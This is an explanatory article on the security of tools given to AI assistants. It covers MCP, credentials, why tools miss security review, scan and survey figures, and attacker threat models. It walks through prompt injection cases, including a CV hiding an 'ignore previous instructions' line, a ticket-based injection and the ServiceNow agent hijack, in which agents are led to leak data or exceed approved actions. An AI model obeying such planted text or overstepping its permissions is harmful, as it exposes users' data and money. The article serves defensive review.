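# Security review of the tools given to AI assistants, and how to list them all

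## What a tool is and how a model is told about it

An AI assistant is a language model running inside an application, called the host. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot pay a refund by itself. Developers let it act by giving it tools, which are functions it can call through the host, such as looking up an order or searching the web. The host runs the model, controls which tools are available to it and passes on its calls. Many developers call this "function calling".

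OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives some typical uses of tools, such as getting today's weather, fetching the account details for a user ID, and issuing a refund for a lost order. The first is harmless, the second accesses personal data, and the third spends money. All of them use the same mechanism, so a security team learns very little from knowing only that an assistant has tools.

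### The path of one call

In a hypothetical example, a customer tells a customer-support assistant that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. To tell the model which tools exist, the host sends it tool definitions along with the customer's message. Each tool definition consists of a tool's name, plain-language description and parameter schema.

The model receives tool definitions as part of its input text. OpenAI injects them into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, and bills for them as input. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar process for Claude models, in which Anthropic's software combines the definitions, some settings and the developer's instructions into a special system prompt.

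The model then produces either an ordinary reply or one or more structured requests, each containing a tool's name and arguments. Here, a request might name a refund tool and give an order number and an amount. No money has moved at this point. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." For an ordinary tool, the host's code reads the request, runs the matching function and sends the output back to the model in a second request, along with the conversation so far. The model may then answer the customer or request another tool, and the host repeats the loop until the model stops requesting tools.

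Any safeguard therefore has to sit in the code between the request and the execution. Some hosts ask the user to confirm the call. *MCP Tools*, an article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the security company Elastic, describes this confirmation as optional, depending on the host's design, and reports that people who use agents now tend to accept every call. A host can also check the user's permissions, or it can run every call without checking. The model cannot make up for a missing check by inspecting the function's code, because it receives only the definition and the result. If the description says that a tool looks up an order, but the code also changes the order, nothing in the model's input shows the discrepancy.

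Sending definitions and running calls are separate jobs in the host's code, so the tools listed for a model can differ from the tools it can call. A listed tool is one whose definition the host shows the model in a given situation. A callable tool is one that will run if a call for it arrives. A sample handler in OpenAI's guide compares the requested name with the names it knows, runs the match, and raises an error for anything else. It doesn't check whether the tool was on the list sent to the model. This is teaching code, and a production host may well add that check. Without it, a tool hidden from a certain user would still run if its name appeared in a request. Many hosts vary the list by role, screen or stage of a task, which creates many opportunities for such a mismatch.

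### What a definition contains

This is a definition for the invented refund tool, in the format that Anthropic's models accept:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds an order to the original payment method. Use only after the customer has confirmed the order number. Do not use for subscriptions.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number, such as A-20417" },
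      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Sum to pay back, in euros" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The host uses the name to match a call from the model to the right tool. The model uses the description to decide whether to call the tool. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. The last part is a schema, written in a standard notation called JSON Schema, that lists the arguments and their types.

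This definition gives only limited protection. The schema requires the order number to be text and the amount to be a number, and a developer could add a fixed maximum. But the schema cannot express that the order must belong to the customer in the conversation, or that the refund must not exceed what that customer paid. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's arguments match the schema, but it would still allow a correctly formatted refund for somebody else's order. The sentence about confirming the order number gives even less protection, because it is an instruction to the model, and the host will run the call whether or not the model followed it.

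Some of the advice that vendors give to improve accuracy also affects security. OpenAI tells developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, for example, the code should supply the order number, and the refund tool should not ask the model for it. This also means that nothing the model reads can change which order gets the refund. Anthropic's advice to merge related operations makes security review harder. It suggests replacing separate tools for creating, reviewing and merging a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) with one tool that takes an "action" parameter. The model then has fewer options to confuse, but a reviewer sees one name for operations with quite different consequences.

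### Where tools live

A tool usually runs in the host's own server code. The host's developers write both the definition and the function, and Anthropic says that such tools account for the vast majority of tool traffic. In a common variation, the model's provider writes the definition and the host still runs the code. Anthropic does this for shell commands, file editing and control of a desktop or browser, and it has trained Claude on those exact definitions.

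Other tools come built in from the provider. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own machines. A developer turns on such a tool in the request, and it has usually already run by the time the response reaches the host. The host can then log the call but can no longer stop it.

A tool can also come from the web page that the user has open. *WebMCP*, a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group and not a web standard, describes a browser interface through which a site's scripts offer functions to an AI agent. Google is building on the idea in Chrome, and its *WebMCP and AI agents* shows a page registering a tool that books a consultation. The script supplies a name, a description, a schema and the function to run, and the browser passes the tool to the user's agent. The people who built the agent may never have seen the tool before the user opened the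 page.

The remaining places are tool servers, programs that offer tools to hosts. A local server runs on the user's own machine, while a remote one runs elsewhere on the network, often at another company. Beretta and colleagues see a higher risk to the system in local servers, which execute commands directly on the user's computer. Their main concern with remote servers is access to data. This distinction is a reasonable start, but OpenAI warns that remote servers can also take action in the services they connect to.

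### MCP and its two basic requests

Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. By July 2026, the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines the host as the AI application and the server as the program that provides the tools. For each server it uses, the host creates a component called a client to handle the connection.

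A client finds out what a server offers by sending the request `tools/list`. The server replies with an array of tool definitions, much like the refund example above. The host does this for every connected server and combines the answers into a single registry for the model. When the model requests one of these tools, the client sends the second request, `tools/call`, with the name and the arguments:

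```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-20417", "amount": 40 }
  }
}
```

The server runs the function and returns the result, or an error if it has no tool by that name. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets the list of tools change over time and depend on the credentials sent with the request. It also lets a definition include annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since the server's author can write anything in them.

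The July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request is now independent. A client can send `tools/call` without ever having sent `tools/list`, so leaving a tool off the list does not prevent a client from calling it. To prevent that, the server has to check access when the call arrives. The specification requires servers to have access controls, which can build on a separate set of authorization rules.

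MCP offers much less on the host's side of the connection. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that the host learns about the tools from the server itself and that a typical host then shows the model all of them. Someone who connects a mail server to search messages may also give the model a tool that deletes every message. Metere's company ships a product that fills this gap, so the paper has a reason to emphasize the gap's size, but it describes the protocol accurately. Host developers can narrow the list if they think to do so. For instance, when OpenAI's own service connects to a remote server for a developer, the developer can name the allowed tools, and the service asks for approval before each call unless the developer turns that off.

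### How a tool differs from an API endpoint

An API endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests from other programs. A tool often calls one. For example, the function for `issue_refund` might only call the refund endpoint of a payment system. Anthropic tells engineers that they can integrate a tool like any other typed interface, except that a language model chooses which function to call based on the conversation.

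This difference matters a lot for security. When a programmer writes a call to an endpoint, a reviewer can see in the source code when the call happens and where each argument comes from. No such line of code exists for a tool. The model selects the tool at run time, based on a description and influenced by whatever text it has read, so the same host with the same definitions may make a different call tomorrow because a customer phrased a complaint differently. Rewriting a tool's description may also change the calls, even though nobody has touched the code, whereas rewriting an endpoint's documentation does not affect the programs that already use it.

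Endpoints, like tools, face unpredictable callers. Anyone can send a forged request to a public endpoint, so a well-built one checks every request, and a tool that passes through it with the right credentials inherits those checks. But an attacker has to reach an endpoint and get past its login to misuse it, while placing some text where the model will read it can be enough to misuse a tool.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

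Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the assistant. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

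In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued against the comparison security engineers naturally make between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives instructions, tool definitions, customer messages and web pages as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Training and filtering make attacks harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever rule them out as parameterised queries rule out SQL injection.

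A model with tools can cause harm beyond giving a bad answer. OpenAI describes a web page that instructs the model to look up a customer in the company's records and put the customer's email address into a web link. When the model fetches the link, the address reaches whoever runs the site, even though the tool for customer records can only read.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority for them. The term dates to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler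 was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing data. UT Austin's lecture *Confused Deputy* traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user for the user's directory and the administrator for the billing file, which the check did not distinguish.

An assistant with tools can be misused in the same way as the compiler, with any text it reads serving as the file name. David C argues that the assistant's problem is worse because a programmer can fix a compiler, while a model remains "inherently confusable". The practical advice is therefore to judge an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. This is an upper limit on the harm, since the injection may fail or the host may block the call. It is convenient for reviewing tools because nobody has to estimate how well a particular model resists manipulation.

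### Whose credentials a tool uses

The most a tool can do depends on its credentials. When the function runs, it has to present them to a database or service to get access, either as the user or under its own identity.

In the first arrangement, the host passes along a token that represents the user, usually under OAuth, a standard that lets people authorize an application to act for them within set permissions called scopes. The service then applies the user's own limits. The scopes can allow more than the tool needs. For example, OpenAI documents ready-made Gmail tools that only search and read, but the scope it lists for reading mail is `gmail.modify`, so the token they use also allows changes to messages.

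In the second arrangement, the tool uses a service account, an identity that belongs to the software and is shared by everyone who uses it. Suppose a customer of the invented product asks the assistant for a stranger's order. The order database would reject the request if the tool used the customer's own token, but it accepts the request from the service account, which has permission to read every order. Only a check in the tool's own code on who is asking can stop the request. The Tymshare compiler had the same problem with the billing file.

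The user's own credentials limit the damage from prompt injection to what that user could have done alone, which for an administrator can be nearly everything. They do not solve the problem, because someone other than the user wrote the malicious text. An employee may be entitled to look up the customer whose address leaked through the link, so the credentials would not block that lookup.

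## Why tools get less security review than API endpoints

A security review of an API usually starts with a list of its endpoints, which reviewers can get from several places. The web framework's route table matches each address to the function that handles it. Many teams also maintain an API specification, often in the OpenAPI format, that describes every endpoint and its parameters. Companies often put an API gateway in front of their services, and its logs show which addresses receive requests. Tools usually appear in none of these, so a reviewer can work through the whole API without learning that the tools exist.

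### Tools are missing from the lists that reviewers use

To add an ordinary tool, a developer writes a function and adds its definition to a list in the host's code. This doesn't create a route, because the host calls the function from within the same program. In the invented customer-support product, `issue_refund` calls the payment system's refund endpoint. The gateway logs that request under the endpoint's address, as it would a request from the refund page, and doesn't record the tool's name. A tool that a web page registers is even harder to find from the server side, because its code runs in the user's browser.

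Remote tool servers often receive all their network requests at a single address. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that MCP's current network transport uses one HTTPS endpoint for the client's messages. A server with forty tools therefore appears as one endpoint in a route table, and adding a tool that deletes records doesn't change that entry. A gateway records the names of the tools only if someone has set it up to interpret MCP. Local tool servers have no network address, because they exchange messages with the host through the input and output streams of a process on the user's machine.

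Some tools never pass through the company's code. Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, points out that security teams can often start from a code repository, a build pipeline or a finished program, but the risk from an agent can arise on a programmer's machine before anyone commits code. A programmer can give a coding assistant new abilities by editing a settings file to connect it to a tool server, and a reviewer who reads every change to the product will not see that edit.

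### Definitions look like documentation

Security reviewers may overlook a tool definition even when it is in the repository. A new route or database query looks like it needs checking, but a tool definition is mostly a few sentences of English and a schema, so it resembles documentation or configuration. The description of the invented refund tool includes the instruction to use it "only after the customer has confirmed the order number". If a product manager shortened this to "use when a customer wants a refund", the change would look like a copy edit, but the assistant might start paying refunds before the customer has confirmed the order number.

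Automated checks of tool definitions are also uncommon. In *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers*, Li (2026) calls descriptions, names and schemas "the parts no one lints", meaning that no one automatically checks them for common mistakes. Li, an engineer who connects tool servers to a production agent, wrote a program to grade them and gave 11 of the 36 servers a D or an F. The worst had 134 errors, 132 of which were parameters without a description. Li attributes the problem to developers generating schemas from existing type or OpenAPI definitions without adding any explanation.

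Li measured whether a model could use the tools, not whether they were safe. However, a missing description also makes a reviewer's job harder. A parameter called `url` with the type "string" might accept only pages on the company's help site, or it might accept any address on the company's internal network. To find out, the reviewer has to read the function's code, if it is available.

### Nobody has to approve a new tool, and two teams share it

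Publishing an API often requires another team to do something, such as open a firewall or add a route to the gateway, which gives security staff a chance to ask questions. But a product team can add a tool to an existing assistant in an ordinary release. If the tool calls an existing endpoint, the product team doesn't need the network team to do anything.

Tool servers are a partial exception because someone has to deploy them, but the defaults make it easy to skip security. Padilla argues that MCP's designers had local servers in mind, which the operating system isolates from strangers, and specified the network transport later. According to Padilla, the easiest way to set up a network server still produces one without authentication, so developers have to know to add it. Public marketplaces are not a reliable substitute for a company's own approval process. The security company OX Security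 reports that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review.

Teams may plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes," according to Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, quoted in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). He says organizations delay because it is hard to define in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to break a workflow that has proved useful.

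The problem is worse when different teams own the tool and the endpoint it calls. In the invented product, the assistant team writes the definition of `issue_refund` and decides when the model can use it, while the payments team runs the refund endpoint. The payments team had its endpoint reviewed before the assistant existed. The assistant team knows the endpoint passed and sees no reason for another review. Both teams are acting reasonably, but nobody has checked whether the endpoint is still safe when a language model chooses which order to refund and how much.

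Some survey evidence suggests that ownership is unclear, although it concerns whole agents and not individual tools. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), only 15% of respondents said that 76–100% of their organization's agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, from 34%, was that 26–50% of agents had one. The Cloud Security Alliance collected 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

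### Endpoint scanners don't test tools

An API scanner typically reads a specification or crawls a site, then sends malformed and unauthorized requests to each address it finds. On a tool server, it may find one address and get an error because its requests aren't MCP messages. To test the tools, the scanner would have to request the list of tool definitions and construct a valid call for each tool. A tool inside the host's own code has no separate address to test. The scanner might still reach the endpoint behind the tool, but that would not reveal a missing check in the tool itself.

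Some flaws in tools also have no equivalent in an ordinary API. For example, a server's author can hide instructions to the model in a tool's description, and a scanner that looks for database errors will not detect them. Padilla wrote a scanner with 34 test modules because existing security products did not cover such flaws.

Several other MCP scanners exist, but their results are hard to use. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, that ran existing scanners on 64,611 servers. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, and the researchers concluded that the ratings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A warning about nearly every server doesn't help a team decide which one to review first, and a low risk score may only mean that the scanner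 never examined the source code.

Using a language model as the scanner does not remove the problem. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used an AI agent to search the source code of MCP servers, and the agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent with the same model removed the obvious errors and kept just over 15,000. An agent with a different model then checked a random 2,287 of those and accepted only 438, which the researchers reviewed by hand. These models are no longer among the best, so newer ones may well do better.

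### The argument that a tool only wraps an endpoint

Teams that skip the security review of a tool can reasonably argue that it seems a waste of time when the tool only calls an endpoint that has already passed one. Cosgrove (2026) takes a similar position on agents in general in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, saying that they amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

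The argument works if three conditions hold. The tool must use the credentials of the user in the conversation, its requests must go through the same checks as any other request, and it must not accept any parameters that the endpoint's reviewers didn't consider. Suppose that `issue_refund` sends the customer's own token to the refund endpoint, which confirms that the order belongs to that customer and limits the refund to the amount paid. A customer who manipulates the assistant can then get only what they could get by calling the endpoint directly. The endpoint's earlier review covers most of the risk, so the tool's reviewer mainly needs to confirm the three conditions.

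A service account breaks the first condition because requests to the refund endpoint no longer identify the customer. Either the endpoint's ownership check fails for everyone or, more likely, the developers exempt the service account from it. Shared credentials seem to be common. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source tool servers and found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on long-lived static secrets, such as API keys. If several people use a server that holds one such key, all their requests reach the service behind it under the same identity. The study examined published code, so it can't show how many of these servers have more than one user.

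A tool may also accept a wider range of parameters than people normally send to the endpoint. Suppose an internal endpoint fetches a document from an address, and the only page that uses it offers a menu of three approved sites. Its reviewers may never have considered what happens with any other address, but a tool that calls the endpoint passes on whatever address the model writes. Padilla found a document-processing server whose `fetch_url` tool accepted any address. When Padilla gave it the internal address from which cloud machines get their credentials, the response took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, a sign that the server could reach that address. The maintainers fixed this with a list of allowed domains.

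A tool also brings in a new caller. Developers of an internal service may rely on the company network to keep strangers out, and putting a tool server in front of the service can remove that protection. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tool server for customer records that its owner meant for internal use but left open to the internet. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Even when the user is entitled to make the request, the caller has changed, because the model now makes the request and text from an outsider can influence it.

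Finally, an endpoint review normally considers one endpoint at a time, while a model can combine several tools in one task. Reading a customer's record and sending an email may each be acceptable, but a model that can do both can email the record to an attacker. The security company Reco warns, in a report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight*, that agents can use their existing permissions to "trigger actions beyond what any owner approved."

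The argument also assumes that somebody has reviewed the endpoint, but companies often have incomplete lists of their endpoints too. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, included "Improper Inventory Management" (API9:2023) in its 2023 list of the ten main API risks. It covers problems such as old API versions still running and undocumented endpoints. Akamai says its discovery product often finds 30–40% more endpoints than a company has documented. Akamai sells the product, so this is not a neutral estimate, but the problem is familiar to most security teams. The difference between tools and endpoints is therefore one of degree. A forgotten endpoint is easier for a reviewer to find because it still has an address and usually a line in a route table, while an unlisted tool often has neither.

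### What scans of public tool servers show

Companies rarely publish their review records, so most of the available numbers come from scans of tool servers on the public internet. In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including code repositories, MCP directories and internet-scanning services, and sent an MCP handshake to each candidate address. Four runs of this search confirmed 640 servers. Padilla then ran the full set of security tests on 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities to maintainers.

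The paper's most prominent figure is that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. Some of those 380 required an API key or a fixed token instead, so the figure is not the share of servers open to anyone, although the paper at one point calls it a rate of "unauthenticated servers". In the third run, Padilla separately counted the servers that let a stranger call a tool without any credential, and found 106 of 464, or about 23%. Some of the fixed tokens were predictable or empty, so the share of servers with no effective protection is probably somewhat higher.

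Both figures are also likely to exceed the true rate for all public servers. If a server answered the first handshake with an authentication error, Padilla didn't count it as confirmed and didn't test it. This excluded many of the servers that required authentication, as a security team would want.

API Evangelist's *Week of June 21* (2026) makes the same mistake with a figure from Microsoft, that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth. The newsletter concludes that the other 91.5% have no solid authorization, but a server without OAuth may still check a key. It uses this conclusion to support the argument that "MCP is just an API". It does make a good point that developers spent fifteen years learning to protect APIs with OAuth, and many are now releasing the same services as tool servers without it.

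Two larger measurements give figures in between. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers using internet-scanning services and recorded how each handled authentication. Aleinikov's *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* uses data from AllMCPs, a directory that regularly contacts the servers it lists.

| Source | Servers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 tested in July 2026 | No OAuth, though possibly a key or token | 380 (91.8%) |
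| Aleinikov | 8,774 in a directory on 30 November 2026 | Returned the list of tools without credentials | 4,664 (53%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 found by internet scanning | No authentication mechanism | 3,233 (40.55%) |
| Padilla | 464 confirmed on 21 July 2026 | Allowed tool calls without credentials | 106 (about 23%) |

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers counting different things. Aleinikov's headline says that 53% of servers have "zero auth", but the data show only that they answered `tools/list`. A server can list its tools publicly and still require credentials to call them, so 53% probably overstates the share that strangers can use. Padilla's 23% is the only figure in the table that concerns calls. The researchers also found their servers in different ways and at different times, so the table can't show whether authentication is getting better or worse.

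*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on another large study, OX Security's *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*. Its findings are not in the table because they concern where the servers are, not whether they ask for credentials. OX Security collected servers from three public registries and looked up 5,095 unique hostnames. Nearly 16% led to machines outside the United States, which matters to a company that has promised to keep data in one country. More than 2% no longer led anywhere, and some of those names were for sale. An attacker could buy one and impersonate the server that used to be there.

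Padilla also found that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security check. He may be right, but the paper also mentions automated tests, temporary previews and developers' laptops, which would go offline however carefully someone had reviewed them. The rate seems to depend heavily on where the servers were found. Aleinikov reports that only 6% of the hosted servers added to the AllMCPs directory in September 2026 were offline at the end of November, although the directory had also removed 16% of September's new listings as spam or duplicates.

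All of this is weak evidence about review inside companies. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a server that appeared to expose a company's database settings and API keys but was most likely a honeypot, a decoy for attracting attackers. Scans also miss tools in a host's own code and servers on private networks, which probably account for most of the tools that companies use. A server without a login may still have been reviewed, since a careful reviewer might decide that a public weather service doesn't need a login.

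Production systems may be better protected. Chi (2026) writes in *State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* that most production deployments are behind gateways and that authentication has largely converged on OAuth 2.1. Chi wrote it for Archestra, an MCP software vendor, so this too comes from an interested party.

### Surveys of companies

Surveys provide more direct evidence, but they cover AI agents in general. None of the figures below compares the share of tools that get a security review with the share of endpoints that do.

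The website Shadow AI Watch reports that only 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval. It attributes the figure to a February 2026 report by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing APIs and agents. The Gravitee report drew on a survey of 919 people in leadership and technical roles and a separate survey of 750 technology executives in the US and UK. The remaining 85.6% includes agents that had partial approval or approval from teams other than security, so the share that nobody reviewed is smaller. Respondents described their own organizations, and nobody checked their answers against deployment records.

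Zorz reports similar results from a larger survey, in which 62% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers agreed that their organization had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval in the past year. "AI tools" here means AI products in general, so the 62% doesn't directly measure review of the functions a model can call.

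Other surveys suggest that many companies couldn't review everything even if they wanted to, because they don't know what they have. In one, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments. Okta, an identity-software company, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*, and fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorized to do. Okta and many of the companies behind similar surveys sell products that address the problem they describe.

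The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A security team's general confidence that it knows what its assistants are doing is therefore poor evidence that it has a complete list of their tools.

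## What an attacker can do with an unreviewed tool

Some tools, such as one that looks up shipping rates, could go unreviewed for years without harming anyone. To decide which tools to list and test first, a security team needs a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they control and what they would gain. Four attackers matter most for an AI assistant: an outsider who can reach a tool server, a legitimate user who wants more than their role allows, a third party whose text the model will read, and a supplier who controls a tool or its definition. The ways these four could attack determine what the inventory has to record about each tool.

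### An outsider who connects directly

This attacker has no account and controls only the messages they send over the network. If they find a tool server that runs calls without checking who sent them, or that accepts a credential they can guess or copy, they can do whatever the server's own credentials allow. For example, Zhou and colleagues found an open server for customer records. A stranger could search it without tricking a model, because no model was involved.

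An inventory would reveal this route if it recorded each tool's network address and the credential a caller must present, not just a description such as "customer lookup, used by sales".

Large organizations use ServiceNow's software for work such as IT support, and ServiceNow's customers can run AI agents that have their own tools. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, reported that a person without a ServiceNow account could run a customer's agents as an administrator. The attacker needed only the administrator's email address. Costello called the attack BodySnatcher.

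The attack started with the connections ServiceNow had added to let outside agents talk to its own. These used the same fixed secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it everywhere. They also matched each incoming message to a ServiceNow account by email address and required no other proof of identity.

An attacker could impersonate an administrator in a chat, but this would have been of little use without a way to start a powerful agent. Administrators generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only after someone had deployed it to a chat channel. Costello found an internal workflow that would start any active agent, deployed or not, as long as the user had permission. One such agent, which ServiceNow shipped to every customer as an example, had a tool that could create records in any table. Costello used the agent to create a new user and make that user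 an administrator.

A confirmation step gives no protection when the attacker is impersonating the person who confirms. ServiceNow had set the tool to run under supervision, so the agent asked for confirmation before each change. Its questions went to an address the attacker couldn't read, but the attacker could wait a few seconds and send a message telling it to proceed, which the agent accepted as the administrator's approval.

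ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the agent within a week of the report. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that the company rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, followed on 12 January 2026. The copy in GCVE, another vulnerability database, includes an assessment that found no exploitation.

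ServiceNow knew about this tool because it had built it, but the published accounts don't show whether anyone there had reviewed it. Customers could see the agent in their admin records but had little reason to think anyone could call it. An inventory limited to deployed agents would have left it out, while one covering all active agents and their tools would have shown an agent that could write to any table and that perhaps nobody was using. AppOmni now advises customers to review agents idle for more than 90 days, which ServiceNow's console can flag.

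### A user who wants more than the role allows

An attacker may be a legitimate user who has already logged in. They control what they type and everything their browser or app sends to the host. They need a tool meant for someone else that their session can still call, and whose function doesn't check their role. Through it, they gain any permissions that the tool's credentials have and they lack.

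The invented customer-support product has this problem. Its staff use the assistant too, and the company wants supervisors to be the only staff who can use `issue_refund`, and only on the case-closing screen. The developers put this rule in the code that builds the list of tool definitions, which adds the refund tool only when a supervisor has that screen open. When an ordinary support employee asks for a refund, the assistant replies that it can't issue one. A reviewer who tried this would probably conclude that the restriction works.

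The code that runs the model's tool calls has no role check and will run any function in the product by name. The developers assumed that the model would never request a tool it hadn't been shown.

That assumption can fail in several ways. The support agent might see the tool's name in an activity log and ask the model to use it, and the model may comply. If the host relies on the browser to report the user's role and screen, the support agent can change the report. A supervisor might also start a conversation and hand the case back, leaving refund calls in the text for the model to imitate.

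The refund then goes to the payment system under a service account that all staff sessions share. The refund endpoint checks that the order exists and that the amount doesn't exceed what the customer paid. A support agent could therefore refund a friend's €400 order that had arrived safely, and the payment log would show only the service account. The endpoint's limit applies to each order, so it would not stop the support agent from refunding others the same way.

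This is how the company's intentions compare with what the product does:

| Inventory field | What the company intended | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Roles that can run the tool | Supervisors | All staff roles |
| Screens where it can run | Case-closing screen | All 12 screens |
| Place of the role check | Never specified | Only in the code that builds the list |
| Identity that the payment system sees | The supervisor | A shared service account |
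| Orders it can refund | Those in cases the supervisor is closing | Any order |

An inventory with a single "access" field would probably list "supervisors" there, which would hide the fault. It needs one field for who should be able to run the tool and another for who can. The second has to come from the code or from a test with an ordinary support agent's session, because the design document only shows who is meant to have access.

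An attacker who takes over an employee's computer also gets that employee's access, so an unreviewed tool is a risk even at a company that trusts its staff. An attacker used an employee's access this way in the October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes Binance's report. During a fake job interview in September, a software engineer downloaded an "assignment" that contained malicious code. On 20 October, the attacker used the engineer's computer to access an internal AI tool and, through it, compromised the machines of two colleagues who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, the attacker used one colleague's computer and credentials stolen from the other to start the theft. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports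 that the FBI blamed a North Korean group and that North Korea denied it.

Binance knew about the AI tool, since it was the company's own, but neither article says whether anyone had reviewed it or how it gave access to other people's machines. "AI tool" may also mean a whole application rather than a single function. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which may mean the old controls were too weak, although a company would probably rebuild anything an intruder had used. If the tool could control colleagues' machines by design, an inventory entry listing the systems it could reach from an ordinary engineer's session would have revealed the risk.

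Tools can also fail to separate one customer's data from another's. Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June, the company found a bug that, according to the disclosure quoted by UpGuard (2025), could have exposed information to "other Asana MCP users" outside the customer's own organization. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says the information could have included team details, discussions and uploaded files. No outside attack caused the exposure, and a user could have received another company's data without trying to.

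Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. The public notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), called this "maintenance". Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, notes that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. The security training organization SANS attributes the flaw to incompletely enforced access control.

Asana's tools were known, but these accounts don't say whether the company had reviewed them before launch. A complete list of tools would not have revealed the fault. Asana states in its developer documentation that an MCP token gives users no additional permissions, and a customer could have copied that into an inventory in good faith. It would have been more useful to record the result of a test in which one customer's account requested another customer's data.

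### A third party whose text the model reads

An attacker using indirect prompt injection controls some text, such as an email, a support ticket or a web page. They need the model to read and obey that text during a session that has a useful tool. If it does, they can do whatever the user in that session can do. To steal data, they also need a way to send it out.

A role check at the time of the call often doesn't stop this attack. If a supervisor asks the assistant to summarize a complaint, and text in the complaint leads the model to issue a refund, the host receives a valid request from a supervisor's session. Adding the missing check to `issue_refund` would stop the dishonest support agent but not the customer who wrote the complaint.

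Support tickets are convenient for such attacks because employees have to read what strangers write in them. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Cato against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes workplace software. An outsider files a ticket containing instructions, an employee uses an AI feature on it, and the model follows the instructions with the employee's privileges. It can then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, recounts a similar demonstration by Invariant Labs using GitHub's MCP server. A malicious post on a public project led an assistant to copy files from a private project into a public one. Every call was valid because the server's access token covered both projects.

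Before BodySnatcher, Costello had found a related problem in ServiceNow, which The Hacker News (2025) reported that November. Agents in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product, can find other agents and use them to help with a task. In AppOmni's test, an administrator had access to one agent that categorized support tickets and another that could read, create and update records. Costello also set up a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

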